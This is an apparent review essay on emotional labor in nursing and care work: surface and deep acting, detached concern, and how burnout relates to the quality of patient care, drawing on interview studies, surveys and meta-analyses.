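# Emotional labor, surface acting and whether care requires feeling

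## Interviews with and observation of nurses and care workers

Emotional labor means managing one's feelings to produce a display that a paid job requires. The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild developed the idea by studying flight attendants, who look after passengers for a few hours and usually never see them again. She wanted to know how having to smile can harm the worker. Nurses wash people, hurt them with needles and sometimes sit with them as they die, so researchers who studied them on the wards also had to ask what a patient gets from a nurse who feels little that day. If she still looks after him well, care may not require feeling.

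### Student nurses, the hospice and the ward

Pam Smith, a British nurse and researcher, made the first study of emotional labor in nursing. She interviewed student nurses in the 1980s, finished a doctorate in 1988 on the hospital ward as a place of learning, and published *The Emotional Labour of Nursing* in 1992. Most students then were salaried apprentices, and Smith recalled in *What's in a smile?* (2025) that they gave 75% of front-line care. The interviews convinced her that keeping up a smile and staying calm was hard work. One student felt more at ease when she knew that the ward sister (the nurse in charge) cared, because she then did not have to take "the caring attitude of the whole ward on my shoulders."

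The student seems to mean something closer to a standard than a feeling, which somebody on the ward has to keep up and which she would keep up alone if she had to. But another student said that sisters influence how students feel as well as how they work, and Smith thinks a sister's emotional tone made nurses listen to patients better. So effort and feeling were hard to separate on these wards.

Nicky James, who studied hospice work, titled her 1992 paper "Care = organisation + physical labour + emotional labour". By emotional labor she meant dealing with other people's feelings, which in a hospice are those of dying patients and their families. None of the three components is a feeling of the nurse's own, so a nurse who felt little on a given day could still provide them all. However, James was arguing that emotional labor is skilled and that hospitals overlook it, not that care can do without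 feeling. Her categories were still in use in 2021, when Jackson, Anderson and Maben's *What is nursing work?* sorted 121 articles published since 1953 into physical, emotional and organizational labor, and added a cognitive category. Emotional labor accounted for 53 of the articles.

Sharon Bolton thought the term "emotional labor" left something out because it lumps together two things that gynaecology nurses in an English National Health Service hospital described to her. The nurses worked to present the detached face of a professional, and they also offered patients authentic caring behavior, which Bolton called a "gift" because no employer had paid for it. The detached face is her evidence that care can go on without matching feeling, but the nurses' distinction between the two suggests that they did not regard the professional face as the whole of care.

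Catherine Theodosius, who collected ward nurses' own accounts of their emotions, raised a different objection to Hochschild's theory. As Badolamenti, Sili and colleagues (2017) report in *What Do We Know about Emotional Labour in the Nursing Profession?*, she held that it misses both the back-and-forth between nurse and patient and unconscious emotional processes. She described one kind of emotional labor as instrumental, in which the nurse settles a patient so that a clinical procedure can go ahead. A nurse can do that well with her mind on the procedure. But Theodosius's point about unconscious emotion is a problem for every study in this group, because a nurse who says she felt nothing may be wrong.

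Henderson (2001) studied how nurses balance engagement and detachment. Badolamenti and colleagues reviewed 27 empirical papers, 15 of them qualitative, and reached much the same conclusion. They found that nurses regard managing this balance as a professional competence and believe certain tasks require a degree of detachment. On this view, a nurse who steps back emotionally to finish dressing a wound is still caring for the patient while doing so.

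The starkest case in the review comes from Reed (2004). A nurse recalls being close to suicide one day, with only a sense of obligation left: "No matter how I was feeling inside, I felt obligated to go to work." The nurse seems to have acted from commitment without any warmth. This is a single recollection, and it doesn't cover how the patients fared on that shift.

### A care home, and hospitals in Ghana

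Fieldwork in a company-run residential care home found that the carers, with the company's encouragement, had come to see their emotional labor as part of their nature. This belief helped to justify their low pay and left them vulnerable to over-involvement and to aggression from residents. It also let them defend the residents' moral interests and see when those interests clashed with the company's economic motives. Research with nurses at two hospitals in Mthatha, South Africa, links the same belief, that emotional care comes naturally to women, to the low value people place on that care.

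The care-home finding makes it hard to draw a simple moral about care without feeling. Emotional involvement was hard on these workers, but it went together with noticing things on the residents' behalf. The fieldwork cannot settle whether a less involved carer would have noticed as much.

Lartey, Osafo and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional experiences and coping strategies of nursing and midwifery practitioners in Ghana*, interviewed 15 nurses and midwives at six public hospitals in the Greater Accra region. Eleven held managerial posts, and their experience ranged from five to 37 years. They knew the job's feeling rules well, meaning the shared norms about what a nurse ought to feel or show. One said that a nurse must always look happy in front of clients because "happy emotions promote healing." Another described having to hold back anger when patients insult the staff from head to toe,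 so as not to do something regrettable.

To keep going, some nurses treated the insults as routine: "You don't take it personal because if you do, you will die early." One nurse claimed to decide when to get angry. Others gave religious reasons, describing nursing as a calling or as work done to please God, and several relied on colleagues and family. Some valued the job mainly for its security in a country where many people have no work.

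The participants also disagreed about acting. One said that she needed to be herself on duty, and that someone who acted all day would never be satisfied. Another described a patient who arrived "in a mess." The nurse bathed her, dressed her, and cried while telling her that she was beautiful. Some of the best care in these interviews came with a lot of feeling, and nothing in them suggests that the feeling hindered it.

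### Detachment as a method

The workers described so far detach themselves, but Isabel Menzies (later Menzies Lyth), a psychoanalyst at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, found a hospital that did this for its nurses. Her study came out in 1959 and 1960. A 2025 review of *The Functioning of Social Systems as a Defence against Anxiety* in the *Prison Service Journal* attributes the study to the high rate at which nurses left the profession. In her own summary, *Nurses Under Stress* (1961), Menzies gives a more modest account, in which the matron wanted a better method of allocating students to practical work and the researchers became interested in the distress they encountered along the way.

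Menzies's explanation starts from the anxiety of being near suffering, death and other people's bodies. Without anyone deciding it, the hospital had organized the work so that nurses felt less of this anxiety. On a typical ward, eight to ten students, with a sister and a staff nurse, looked after about thirty patients. Each student did a few tasks for many patients and so got close to none. Nurses referred to patients by bed number or illness. The service moved students from ward to ward, and they learned from repeated partings not to become attached. Precise instructions left them few decisions, and staff checked and rechecked the decisions that remained. If a nurse became upset on duty, colleagues told her, briskly and kindly, to pull herself together.

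Richard Smith (2014) lists ten such defenses in *Work from the 1950s that can help us reform healthcare today*. One is the belief that "nurses are born not made," which spared nurses the anxiety of having to develop. The care-home carers held a similar belief half a century later. Smith quotes Menzies on the purpose of the whole system, which was to help people "avoid the conscious experience of anxiety, guilt, doubt, and uncertainty."

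Menzies writes that the nurses cared deeply about their patients' welfare and that warm attachments formed despite the system. She also saw something decent in the rule that any patient is the same as any other, since it implied that all patients should receive the same careful nursing. A nurse who follows that rule gives good care even to patients she dislikes, and she does not seem to need any particular feeling for each of them to do so.

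She still judged the defenses harshly. They worked by evasion, so nurses never learned to face what frightened them, and their stress stayed high. Students who were not allowed to make decisions did not learn that they could make good ones. Patients thanked "the nurses" or "the hospital," so individual nurses missed the gratitude that might have balanced the strain. The better students suffered most, and a significant number of them gave up training. Sawbridge and Hewison (2013), in *Thinking about the emotional labour of nursing*, conclude that hospital boards should consider routine support for staff, because unsupported emotional labor contributes to poor care.

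Medicine deliberately taught a version of detachment. According to American Medical News (2011), cadaver dissection became a way in the mid-20th century for students to learn a skill that medical sociologists named "detached concern." The phrase comes from a 1963 essay by the psychiatrist Harold Lief and the sociologist Renée Fox, who meant that the doctor stays concerned for the patient while keeping enough distance to be able to work. Researchers still use it for students who dissect cadavers, as Tseng and Lin (2015) did in *"Detached concern" of medical students in a cadaver dissection course*.

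Later writers often reduce "detached concern" to detachment. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* describes the old ideal as an intellectual relation to the patient that excludes feeling, and traces it to the physician William Osler, who held in 1906 that doctors must neutralize their emotions in order "to see into" their patients. The best-known critic of detachment denies that neutralizing emotion helps doctors do this.

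Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, objects that detached clinicians miss what patients need. A frightened or ashamed patient may not say so, and a clinician who has put her own emotions aside has lost one way of noticing. Halpern instead recommends "engaged curiosity," which *Empathy in patient care* quotes her as defining as a "genuine, emotionally engaged interest in learning more" about the patient's emotional perspective. Her side has largely won the argument over ideals. Even *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of clinical empathy, grants that empathy has slowly replaced detached concern as medicine's core value over some twenty years.

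The objection has a gap, which the same critique's terms help describe. Affective empathy is an emotional response to what someone else feels, while cognitive empathy is the ability to understand that person's state of mind from their own perspective. If clinicians can notice what matters through cognitive empathy alone, then Halpern has shown only that they must pay attention to emotion, which an emotionally detached clinician can do. If they notice it only when they feel something themselves, a detached clinician will keep missing things however hard she tries. Halpern plainly believes the second, but the interview studies contain anecdotes that support each view.

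### Does detached concern protect the worker?

Psychologists have since tried to measure concern and detachment separately. In *Exhausted through client interaction*, Lampert, Unterrainer and Seubert (2019) define concern as warmth and compassion for clients with some visible response to them, and detachment as keeping an emotional distance to regulate one's own state. They surveyed 108 people three times over eight months and sorted them into five profiles. The participants worked in healthcare, teaching and social work, mostly in Austria and Germany.

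| Profile | Concern | Detachment | Share of the 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | low | high | 33% |
| Empathic | high | moderate | 31% |
| Balanced | high | high | 21% |
| Boundless | high | low | 8% |
| Moderately uninvolved | low | moderate, rising | 7% |

The balanced group was the least exhausted over the eight months. A stable or growing risk of exhaustion appeared mainly in the groups with moderate or low detachment. Earlier one-off surveys, summarized by Lampert and colleagues, had found that detached workers were less exhausted than empathic ones, and that people low to moderate on both scales were worst off. These findings suggest that detachment provides most of the protection against exhaustion, and that empathy does little harm or even helps when a worker is also detached.

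The evidence is thin, though. The researchers recruited participants largely through their contacts, the participants rated themselves, and the two smallest profiles contain eight or nine people each. The direction of cause is also unclear, since exhaustion could reduce concern and distance as easily as a lack of them could cause exhaustion. A survey of 294 French general practitioners, *To be or not to be empathic*, has the same weakness but found a similar pattern. Doctors who scored high on taking the patient's perspective had 0.37 times the odds of burnout of those who scored low. The odds ratio was 0.57 for high empathic concern and 0.31 for doctors high on both.

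The 33% of people in the detached profile are relevant to whether care requires feeling, because they report keeping their distance and feeling little concern, yet they continue to work with clients. Lampert and colleagues measured how tired these people were, but not how well they looked after their clients.

### Four states behind one calm face

In the literature, "detachment" refers to quite different states. A nurse described as detached may have chosen to keep a distance, or may be numb, indifferent, or hiding irritation. To the patient, the nurse can look equally composed in each case.

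Care workers can choose to distance themselves from a feeling only if they have it. Lampert and colleagues insist that a professional ideally has to notice an emotion before regulating it. A worker who chooses distance could let the feeling in but holds it off, for the patient's sake or to get through the week. Menzies's nurses seem to do this at least some of the time. They were brisk with each other on the ward but gave each other a good deal of support as friends off duty.

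A numb nurse has no feeling to suppress. She tries to feel the sympathy that the situation calls for and cannot. Clear reports of this are surprisingly hard to find. The title of a British thesis on emergency nursing, *'I don't have any emotions'*, sounds like one, but its subtitle links the remark to feeling rules and surface acting (changing the display without changing the feeling). The speaker may have been numb, or may have said what emergency nurses think they are supposed to say. A numb nurse can also mind being numb, which distinguishes her from someone who has stopped caring about the patient.

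*An Examination of the Emotional Labour of Nurses Working in Prison*, a thesis that began from interviews with nine nurses in three prisons in England and Wales, distinguishes two kinds of emotional labor: faking an emotion one does not have and hiding an emotion one does have. Numb nurses do the first and irritated nurses do the second. A nurse who hides irritation is therefore caring against a feeling rather than without one, which takes more willpower. Badolamenti and colleagues report that nurses use surface acting especially with patients whom they hold responsible for their own condition.

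Irritation can even be a sign of concern. One of the Ghanaian nurses was upset with parents who waited until the last minute to bring in a sick child, which would not upset someone who didn't care what happened to the child.

Indifference, in which the worker no longer minds, is the only one of these conditions that clearly excludes care in any ordinary sense of the word. Interviews are a poor way to find it, because few people volunteer for a study of caring to report that they don't care. Researchers can also mistake other things for it. Sharp, in *Don’t nurses care anymore?*, found nurses who were committed to compassionate practice but could not keep it up, because their workplaces put efficiency and finished tasks ahead of people. They suffered moral distress, and some fell into defensive practices. A patient whom such a nurse hurried past would have seen indifference. Researchers could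 tell such a nurse from an indifferent one by what she does when a patient needs something that is not on the task list and she has time to give it, but very few of these studies observe this.

### What an interview can establish

Interviews are good evidence of how carers understand their own commitment. When people in these studies explain why they carry on while feeling flat or angry, they mention obligation, God, professional standards, colleagues and wages much more readily than a rush of sympathy. This makes it implausible that carers themselves think of care as only a feeling.

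Nurses do not always explain their work consistently. Lartey and colleagues label two remarks with the same participant's letter. In one, the nurse says she does her best because God will reward her. In the other, she says she stays for the money at the end of the month and wants to leave the field altogether. Both may be true of one tired person, but a study that printed only the first would have made her seem wholly devoted to the work. The Ghanaian nurses also did not describe their emotional labor as faking, whereas media workers in an earlier Ghanaian study did describe theirs that way. Lartey and colleagues attribute the difference to the seriousness of healthcare, but it could equally be that nurses are uncomfortable using the word "faking" about patients.

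Observation can show what interviews miss. The nurses Menzies studied disapproved of calling patients by bed number, and senior nurses taught against it, but students kept doing it because it made the work easier to bear. An interviewer who asked for their views would have recorded the disapproval but could have missed the practice. For much the same reason, a more recent study of two English emergency departments combined first-hand observation with 18 interviews. It identified four feeling rules particular to that setting.

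Neither method shows whether the care was good. The researchers mostly spoke to staff, and to staff who had stayed in the job. A nurse can sincerely report that routine got her through a bad month and that her patients were no worse off. She would know about the medicines she gave late, but not about the question a patient decided not to ask her. A clinician who had missed something in the way Halpern describes would have no reason to mention it to an interviewer.

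## What surface acting does to workers and to the people they serve

Psychologists have tried to get around some of these limits by giving hundreds of workers the same questionnaire. In fewer studies, they also question customers to check whether a worker's feigned warmth has the intended effect on them. They have done much of this research in shops and call centers, where encounters last a few minutes, and have rarely questioned patients.

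### How researchers measure acting

Hochschild took the ideas of surface acting and deep acting from the theater. In deep acting, a worker changes the feeling itself so that the outward display follows from it. A nurse might remind herself that the man shouting at her is frightened, and then be able to speak to him kindly without forcing it.

Researchers use questionnaires to find out which technique people use. In *Collegial surface acting emotional labour, burnout and intention to leave*, Theodosius, Koulouglioti and colleagues (2020) gave 118 nurses in the south-east of England the Emotional Labour Scale, a common 15-item questionnaire. The nurses rated, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), how often they did things like "Resist expressing your true feelings." Other surface-acting items cover pretending and faking, as Grandey and Gabriel (2015) explain in *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*. Deep-acting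 items measure how much effort a worker puts into feeling what the job requires, or how often she rethinks a difficult exchange to improve her mood. A version for Chinese nurses has seven items on surface acting, three on deep acting and four on how strictly the hospital prescribes the emotions nurses should show.

Grandey and Gabriel find several faults in these scales. Surface-acting items tend to measure bad mood and stress as well as acting, which inflates any correlation with stress. The scales also combine hiding a feeling and faking one into a single score. Low scores are ambiguous, because a nurse who is fond of her patients and a nurse who has stopped trying to be pleasant can both truthfully answer that they never act. Some researchers have therefore added a separate scale for genuine expression, or showing a feeling one already has.

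The fault that matters most for the question of care is that deep acting items measure workers' attempts to feel the emotions they show. A high score may therefore reflect a worker's motivation as much as what she ends up feeling. If deep actors turn out to serve people better, their effort could be the reason, and the feeling might add little.

### Strain and performance

Hülsheger and Schewe (2011), in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, pooled 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. They examined surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance, the gap between what a worker feels and what the job's rules require. Both correlated positively with signs of impaired well-being (.39 to .48) and negatively with job attitudes (−.24 to −.40).

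A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one score does not help in guessing the other. A correlation of .45 is near the top of the range for well-being. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, then out of 100 workers who surface-act more than the typical worker, about 65 will also be more worn out than the typical worker, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The tendency is clear, but about 35 of the 100 will be less worn out than the typical worker.

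Hülsheger and Schewe found correlations between surface acting and job performance of −.20 to −.05. At −.10, about 47 of 100 heavy surface actors would do their jobs better than the typical worker. So people who fake a lot tend to be noticeably worse off while working nearly as well as everyone else. This is probably the most helpful result in the literature for someone who thinks good conduct doesn't require the matching feeling, although these studies mostly measured how well people served customers.

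Later reviewers reached similar conclusions about strain. In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey (2023) pooled 545 correlations from 175 studies and concluded that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees, depending on whether they use surface or deep acting. The effects differed in size between collectivist and individualist cultures. This fits a comparison cited by Grandey and Gabriel, in which surface acting distressed people less in cultures that prize social harmony. They also cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues, in which surface acting was still linked to strain after the researchers allowed for negative personality traits, which may make a person both fake more and tire sooner.

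For nurses alone, the pooled evidence is much weaker. Kaya (2026), in *Emotional Labor and Burnout Among Nurses*, found a moderate positive correlation between emotional labor and burnout, the work syndrome of emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a detached or callous attitude toward the people served) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. But Kaya pooled only seven studies and did not separate surface acting from deep acting. If the two are related to burnout in opposite directions, the combined correlation depends on how much of each the nurses did.

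Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 nurses at one hospital in Jiangsu, China, for *The relationship among emotion regulation, emotional labor, and job burnout*. Nurses who did more surface acting tended to report more burnout (a correlation of .71), while those who did more deep acting tended to report less (−.48). The .71 is very high for this kind of research, and some of it probably comes from the method. Each nurse rated her acting and her burnout in one sitting of 10 to 15 minutes, so a bad day could raise both scores. Zhou and colleagues warn that their statistical check cannot rule this out.

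Theodosius and colleagues found smaller correlations in England, where emotional labor toward patients correlated at about .36 with both exhaustion and depersonalization. Oddly, emotional labor toward colleagues correlated just as strongly with both. A nurse who puts on a pleasant face for a bullying ward manager seems to be in much the same position as one who does so for a patient. Whatever wears these nurses out is not limited to showing patients more warmth than they feel.

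### Why faking might wear people out

One explanation is that holding back a scowl takes effort and attention. According to the theory of ego depletion, people have a limited supply of self-control, and a worker who uses it to control her expression has less left for her task. Grandey and Gabriel describe laboratory simulations of service work in which people who had to regulate their emotions did worse afterwards on tests of attention, decision-making and physical effort. The impairment appears specific to suppressing feelings, as people who tended to rethink the situation instead did better at their tasks.

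If this holds on a ward, surface acting could harm even patients who never notice the acting, because a nurse may be counting tablets while trying to look calm. However, well-motivated people can override depletion, at least for a while, and nurses often have strong reasons to concentrate. The simulations used service tasks, so they don't show how large any such risk to patients is.

Hochschild's explanation was emotive dissonance, the strain of a lasting gap between what a person feels and what she shows. Surface acting keeps that gap open, while deep acting is an attempt to close it. Hülsheger and Schewe found that workers who do not feel what their job expects, a state called emotion-rule dissonance, tend to have poorer well-being, and that surface acting accounted for only part of this link. A numb nurse, for example, might be troubled by the numbness itself.

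Other findings fit the dissonance account. Surface acting distresses people more if they place a high value on being authentic, and less if they are extraverts, presumably because a cheerful display is closer to their natural manner. Grandey and Gabriel add that emotional labor does less harm to the health of workers who fully identify with their role. So a nurse committed to her patients might be harmed less by a smile she doesn't feel, since it serves something she believes in. But in one study, workers with more autonomy suffered less strain from surface acting. This contradicts the dissonance account, which predicts that acting under compulsion should bother people less because they can attribute it to the job.

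The other person's response may also matter. A customer who takes a smile as genuine may smile back or say something kind, which gives the worker a little energy. Deep acting also takes effort, but these responses may make up for that effort, which would explain why deep acting has so little relation to exhaustion. Grandey and Gabriel knew of no direct test of this idea. Menzies's nurses, who missed out on individual thanks, may have lacked this source of energy.

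In one study, financial rewards reduced the dissatisfaction that went with surface acting, though the researchers could not say whether pay also protects against burnout. Support from colleagues also appears to help. Hospital staff burned out less from surface acting with patients when people in their work group could be honest with each other about their feelings. This suggests that a nurse can keep up a professional face for patients more safely if she can be open with her colleagues.

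### Which comes first

All these explanations depend on the acting coming before the exhaustion. The exhaustion could easily come first, since an exhausted nurse has less warmth to show and has to fake more of it. Something else could also cause both. In one diary study, employees reported more surface acting and less deep acting on days when customers were less pleasant, and unpleasant customers are tiring however workers deal with them.

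Researchers distinguish these possibilities by measuring acting and strain at least twice. They check whether acting at the start predicts a later change in strain among people who began equally strained, then run the same check in the opposite direction. Grandey and Gabriel cite studies from 2002 and 2010 that measured workers over time in this or a similar way, and report that the usual conclusion still holds. This supports the view that surface acting contributes to strain, but a condition that stays bad throughout the study, such as short staffing, could still cause both the acting and the strain.

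Studies over shorter periods show how quickly this can happen. Wagner and colleagues (2014) found that daily surface acting was associated with changes in anxiety. In a call-center simulation by Gabriel (2013), participants took a call from a hostile customer, played by a confederate, then listened to the recording and continuously rated how they had felt and acted. When the customer became rude, participants' mood dropped and their surface acting rose sharply, while deep acting rose more slowly. Both kinds of acting then seemed to steady their mood. So acting may help a worker through a difficult moment even if years of it wear her down. Pinkawa and Dörfel (2024) reviewed studies that question workers repeatedly during their day, and write that this kind of research is only beginning.

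Among nurses, it is mostly unknown whether emotional labor causes the outcomes linked to it or results from them. *The Level and Outcomes of Emotional Labor in Nurses* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 quantitative studies, 39 of which measured everything only once. A few studies also went against the usual pattern. In one, nurses who did more emotional labor were less depressed, and in another, nurses who did more surface acting were more satisfied with their jobs. The studies used more than ten different scales, so it is hard to tell whether these nurses differ from others or whether the researchers measured something else.

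### Whether people notice, and whether they mind

A worker's strain says little about what the other person gets. For that, researchers have to vary the display or question both parties.

In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues hired actors to play service employees and had 223 consumers deal with them. The actors smiled either a little or a lot, and used either surface or deep acting. The authenticity of the display affected how customers felt afterwards. The amount of smiling did not, although the researchers had expected customers to catch a good mood from a smile more or less automatically.

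In *Is "service with a smile" enough?* (2005), Grandey, Fisk and colleagues varied how authentic an employee's friendliness looked, and customers were more satisfied when it seemed authentic. Their design tests how looking authentic affects the person watching, but not what the employee feels. A good enough actor could in principle look authentic without feeling friendly.

In real encounters, employees' smiles went with customer satisfaction. Barger and Grandey (2006), in *Service with a smile and encounter satisfaction*, had coders record the strength of employees' and customers' smiles at three points and then surveyed 173 customers. Customers mimicked the smiles, but their judgment of the service, rather than their mood, explained why employee smiling went with satisfaction. They seem to have treated a smile as a sign that the employee was doing the job well. This is compatible with the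 experiment with actors, in which more smiling did not change customers' feelings.

If people read a smile as information, they learn something different from a smile they believe is fake, which helps to explain why detection matters. Grandey and Gabriel describe a field study by Groth and colleagues (2009) of employees paired with the customers they served. Deep acting improved customers' ratings because customers judged the employee to be more oriented to service. Surface acting lowered that judgment only when customers correctly detected it.

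Chi and colleagues (2011) found in a laboratory study and a field study that deep acting directly improved tips and customers' ratings, while the effect of surface acting depended on how extraverted the worker was. Wang (2017) reports that a display's intensity and authenticity affect customer loyalty differently depending on customers' epistemic motivation, meaning how much they want to understand their situation. Patients usually have good reason to want that understanding, and some will study a nurse's face for news about their condition.

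These findings suggest that faked warmth can work if nobody notices it is fake. Deep acting still does better in the pooled results. Hülsheger and Schewe put its correlation with customer satisfaction at .37, which means that about 62 of 100 workers who do more deep acting than average would have customers who are more satisfied than average. Its correlation with emotional performance, meaning how well the worker's display meets the job's requirements, was .18.

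It is doubtful that feeling produces this advantage. Deep-acting scales partly measure motivation, and Grandey and Gabriel point to laboratory research with the reverse result. When experimenters tell people which technique to use, suppressing an expression changes what observers see more effectively than rethinking the situation does. Assigning the technique leaves less room for motivated people to choose deep acting and indifferent people to choose surface acting. So some of deep acting's advantage at work may come from the employees who choose it. They tend to want to give good service already, which is closer to a commitment than to a feeling.

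However, genuine expression seems to predict customers' reactions even after accounting for deep acting. Someone who already likes a customer may do small things that someone trying to summon the feeling does not. In the experiment with actors, though, customers responded to the display of deep-acting performers, who had presumably summoned the feeling for a stranger as part of a paid role. Even if the feeling was real for a few minutes, it would be odd to say that the performers cared about the 223 consumers.

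Observers can't reliably tell what a worker feels from her face. In early field studies, how friendly employees looked was unrelated to the mood they reported. They appear to have been following the job's rules about which emotions to show. Because workers can show warmth they don't feel, a researcher who codes smiles has not measured their concern for the people they serve.

### Midwives and nurses

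The closest hospital equivalent to the paired studies comes from a birthing room in Israel. Drach-Zahavy, Buchnic and Granot (2016), in *Antecedents and consequences of emotional work in midwifery*, followed 104 births attended by 24 midwives, with questionnaires immediately after labor and again 48 hours later. The more a midwife had surface-acted at a birth, the worse the woman's experience was. The association was modest, with a standardized coefficient of −.155, which can be read roughly like a correlation.

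In the midwife study, the link between deep acting and a woman's satisfaction depended on whether she perceived the midwife as deep acting. The researchers conclude that authenticity matters especially when the woman reads the midwife accurately. As with the customers, the result depended partly on what the recipient noticed, and not only on the midwife's private effort to feel something. Later writers simplify this finding. Feng, Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that deep acting improved the women's experience of birth.

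The type of birth may explain some of the harm attributed to surface acting. Midwives surface-acted more at instrumental births, where staff use forceps or suction to deliver the baby, and less when the woman had an epidural or was having her first child. They did more deep acting at first births. A frightening instrumental birth could make a midwife put on a calm face and also leave the mother with a bad memory. The sample was also small and came from one place, and each midwife attended about four of the births on average.

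*The role of team climate in the management of emotional labour* reports a survey of 201 Australian nurses that measured faking an emotion separately from hiding one, which most scales combine. Nurses who faked emotions more tended to rate the quality of care lower. Hiding emotions predicted burnout, and through burnout a stronger intention to leave. The strength of the link between hiding and burnout depended on the climate in the nurse's team.

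The survey is directly relevant to the difference between irritated nurses, who hide a feeling, and numb nurses, who fake one. Hiding feelings was associated with worse outcomes for the nurses themselves, and faking them with worse outcomes for their patients. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the view that care is just as good without the feeling.

But the nurses rated their own care, and what they reported has at least two other possible explanations. A nurse who feels like a fraud may judge her work harshly even if her patients would not. Or a shortage of staff may leave nurses with too little time to do the job properly and also drain them of warmth. The researchers would have needed ratings from patients, or records of what the nurses did, to choose between these explanations.

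Self-rating is also the weak point of the largest recent attempt to link emotional labor to nurses' performance in emergency departments. In *Relationship Between Emotional Labor and Job Performance in Emergency Nurses*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 nurses at eight Chinese hospitals. Surface acting had no link with performance, and deep acting was linked to it only indirectly, through the nurses' caring ability and communication skills. The nurses rated their own performance at an average of 4.53 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish good nurses from better ones.

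Feng, Huang and colleagues measure caring ability by knowing, courage and patience, where patience means being able to endure and persevere. None of these is the same as feeling warmly toward someone. Their finding that deep acting works through caring ability therefore links an effort to feel with capacities that a rather cool nurse could have in abundance. Communication alone accounted for more of the indirect effect than caring ability alone (.100 against .022), and a further .071 ran through the two together.

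Both groups of researchers recommend that managers encourage deep acting, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues want training in emotional management for this purpose. The surveys cannot show that this would help, because nurses who already do a lot of deep acting may differ from the rest in temperament, workload or patients. Testing it would require teaching deep acting to some nurses and not others, then comparing how their patients fared.

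Patients are almost entirely missing from this research. The 41 studies reviewed by Feng, Zhang and colleagues connect emotional labor with 52 outcomes, including burnout, resilience, absence from work and intention to quit. All 52 outcomes concern the nurse or her employer. This may be partly because the reviewers selected studies with personal or work-related outcomes and excluded research on other kinds of health worker. But they had also set out to find patient outcomes, and they had to turn to the midwives for an example. Burnout researchers have looked at outcomes for patients more often, but burnout is different from surface acting, and either can occur without the other.

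The gap matters because surface acting is so common. *Emotional labor and its influencing factors of clinical nurses* surveyed 1,279 nurses at three Chinese hospitals and found that 84% fell into a group with a high level of emotional labor, mainly surface acting. About 14% were in the group that relied on deep acting, and hardly anyone scored low overall. Other surveys have found nurses using deep acting more, so the share probably varies with the hospital and the questionnaire. Still, many patients must at some point be cared for by a nurse who is surface acting, and nobody has measured whether this helps or harms most of them.

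### From the shop to the ward

Some of the results from shops probably carry over to hospitals. Holding back anger presumably takes effort at a bedside as it does at a checkout, and surface acting correlates with strain among both nurses and customer service workers. The results about the people served are harder to apply to hospitals.

Hennig-Thurau's consumers had one short encounter, like most airline passengers, but a patient may see the same nurse every day for a week, often at bad moments. This gives the patient more chances to notice that the nurse's warmth is faked. It also gives the nurse more chances to show through her actions that she is reliable, and a patient who has learned this might forgive a forced smile. Grandey and Gabriel ask how far the field's assumptions hold in closer relationships, beyond low-status workers and one-time customers.

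Nurses also have to show a wider range of emotions. Lennard, Scott and Johnson (2019) observe in *Turning Frowns (and Smiles) Upside Down* that the consensus against surface acting comes from settings where employees have to look positive, such as customer service. A nurse dressing a bad wound has to look unworried, and one speaking to a bereaved family should not smile broadly. In an experiment with poll-takers on a campus, having to look neutral led to more suppression than having to look friendly. If that applies to nurses, the composed professional face that Bolton's gynaecology nurses described may strain them more than smiling would, and studies of workers who have to smile will not detect that strain.

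Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of success. In a shop, it is a reasonable measure of whether an encounter was pleasant, but even there it can mislead. In one study that Grandey and Gabriel cite, friendlier staff kept people in shoe stores longer but did not get them to buy more. A patient's satisfaction matters in itself, particularly in childbirth or in a hospice, where comfort is a large part of what staff are trying to provide. But a patient can be happy with a nurse who overlooked an infection, or annoyed at being woken at night to be checked for one, so satisfaction does not reliably measure the quality of medical care.

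The research on customers also mostly doesn't address Halpern's worry that detached clinicians miss what patients need. A customer who wants a pair of shoes usually says so, and the paired studies tested whether customers liked how the shop assistant treated them. The studies could not show whether an assistant who felt nothing would miss a need the customer never mentioned.

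## Whether burned-out clinicians give worse care

Hospitals and insurers record falls, infections, wrong doses and deaths, so researchers can check whether patients come to harm when the people looking after them have little feeling left. They have mostly studied burnout, because so many clinicians have already answered questionnaires about it. If good care needs only will and conduct, the patients of a burned-out but committed nurse should do about as well as anyone else's.

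Burnout is an awkward proxy for lost feeling, though. Only one of its three parts, depersonalization, is an attitude toward patients. A nurse may be emotionally exhausted because she feels a great deal for her patients or because she has too many of them. In either case, a single burnout score groups her with a nurse who has stopped caring about her patients.

### What goes along with burnout in nurses

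The largest collection of evidence suggests that burnout is bad for patients. In 2024, Tait Shanafelt of Stanford University and colleagues pooled 85 studies of 288,581 nurses in 32 countries. Firth reports in *Nurse Burnout* that burnout was associated with lower patient satisfaction, lower scores in nurses' own ratings of quality, and a weaker safety climate, meaning that staff thought their workplace took safety less seriously.

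The researchers expressed each result as a standardized mean difference so that they could combine studies that used different scales. This is the burned-out group's average score minus the other group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A value of −0.5 means the burned-out group's average is half a standard deviation worse.

| Outcome | Standardized mean difference |
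|---|---|
| Safety climate | −0.68 |
| Missed care | −0.58 |
| Patient satisfaction | −0.51 |
| Quality of care, rated by nurses | −0.44 |
| Adverse events | −0.42 |
| Medication errors | −0.30 |
| Infections caught in hospital | −0.20 |
| Patient falls | −0.12 |
| Pressure ulcers | no association |
| Standardized mortality | no association |

If scores follow a bell curve, the figure for satisfaction means that about 70 of 100 nurses without burnout would have patients who are more satisfied than those of a typical burned-out nurse. If burnout made no difference, the number would be 50. The number is about 67 for nurse-rated quality and only 55 for falls. The pooled studies show no association between burnout and standardized mortality, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients as ill as its own.

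The links between burnout and worse care tend to be strongest for outcomes that depend on somebody's opinion. A burned-out nurse may well rate her hospital's safety climate poorly regardless of what happens to the patients. Patients also seem less satisfied when their nurses are burned out, which is harder to explain this way because patients don't fill in the burnout questionnaire.

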